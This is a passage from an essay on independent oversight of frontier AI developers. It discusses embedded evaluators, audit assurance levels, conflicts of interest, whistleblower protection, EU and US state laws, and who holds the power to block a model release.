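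| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace | OpenAI's safety committee receives the full findings |
| January 2026 audit proposal | Standard terms would stop companies shopping for lenient auditors | Alternatives to payment by the company, still to be worked out | An "auditor of auditors" |

Accenture, the consulting firm, is one of Anthropic's other evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but Moore's experiments suggest that people who know about a conflict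 of interest can still underestimate its effect on them.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), proposes that auditors examine a company's safety and security as a whole, including its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions. Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels to show how far the auditor had relied on the company's word. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Level 2, the near-term goal for leading developers, requires more private information and less trust in the company's statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at level 3 or 4.

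The most useful part of the proposal for the Gujarat problem is a body that would audit the auditors. Brundage and colleagues model it on the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the scandals that destroyed Arthur Andersen. It could withdraw bad auditors' accreditation, which would give auditors a reason to be strict even with a company that paid them. The paper's contributors include employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who could expect more work if governments adopted the proposal. Their financial interest makes outside supervision of the auditors more important, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

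Assessors can also lose their independence without taking money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks accounting rules would disqualify many of METR's staff.

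METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which is some evidence that it can judge its friends independently. Gyges's argument that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has is stronger, because METR might soften a report for fear of losing access.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act rules for makers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice. The code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, but it doesn't require the evaluators' approval for release. It makes exceptions for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, and for a company that searches early but can't find a qualified evaluator, so the shortage of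 experts could weaken the rule.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, though it doesn't require outside evaluation. Every three months by default, these developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which gives the state some information about models the public has never seen.

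SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer can't punish employees who work on severe risks for telling the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly.

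This would have helped OpenAI's staff, who before 2024 risked losing their shares if they criticised the company after leaving. But it may not cover engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety, or embedded assessors, who work for somebody else. Charnock and colleagues therefore want contracts to protect assessors who report serious dangers to the authorities.

Illinois goes furthest in requiring audits. Under SB 315, from 2026, large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act, including its rule that they publish a safety framework. These audits will have little or no track record by December. They also have the same weakness as the old system in Gujarat, which is that the company hires its own auditor. Even a company that complied fully could release a dangerous model if its published framework allowed it.

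### Who can stop the release?

An assessor who can publish findings but cannot block a release may still influence the decision. In the earlier example, a company stood to gain about 0.19 from releasing a model with a 3% risk, although society would lose from the release. A critical report would change the company's decision only if bad publicity reduced its expected gain by more than 0.19, over a third of the 0.5 benefit it hoped to capture. At a risk of 1.5%, still above society's threshold, the reduction would have to exceed two-thirds of that benefit. Publication is therefore likely to stop the riskiest releases but miss many others that are still too risky for society.

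OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can do more, because it has the legal power to halt a release. It will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to combining inside knowledge, an outside assessment and a veto. But the pilot began only in December and covers only one part of OpenAI's testing. The committee must also be willing to use its veto against executives it works with regularly.

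Paul Christiano's appointment to the committee in September shows how hard it is to define independence. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded the organisation from which METR separated. He has served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and worked for the US government's testing centre. Rules as strict as those for financial auditors might exclude someone with so many connections. But almost anyone who understands these models well enough to question OpenAI's researchers has worked with some of those researchers. Charnock and colleagues argue that excluding all such people from assessments would be impractical and undesirable.

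His public warning about the AI industry, including OpenAI, suggests that he hasn't simply adopted the executives' view. But his independence will be properly tested only when they want to launch a model and he thinks they shouldn't. Outsiders may not find out what happens then, since OpenAI's posts on GPT-6 Astra didn't mention any decision by the committee. If the committee published its decisions and any dissents, people could judge its independence by its actions rather than its members' past employers.

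A licensing agency would not depend on the company's own directors, and it could put the burden of proof on the developer, as the FDA did with thalidomide. But the agency might still want a launch for political reasons, or might leave most of the checking to the builder, as the aviation regulator did with Boeing. Embedded assessors could reduce that reliance on the builder by reporting to the agency in full. They would need a legal right to do so, because otherwise the government would see only what the company agreed to show it. Anthropic could refuse the British MPs without legal penalty, but a company that needed a licence would find it much harder to withhold the evidence.
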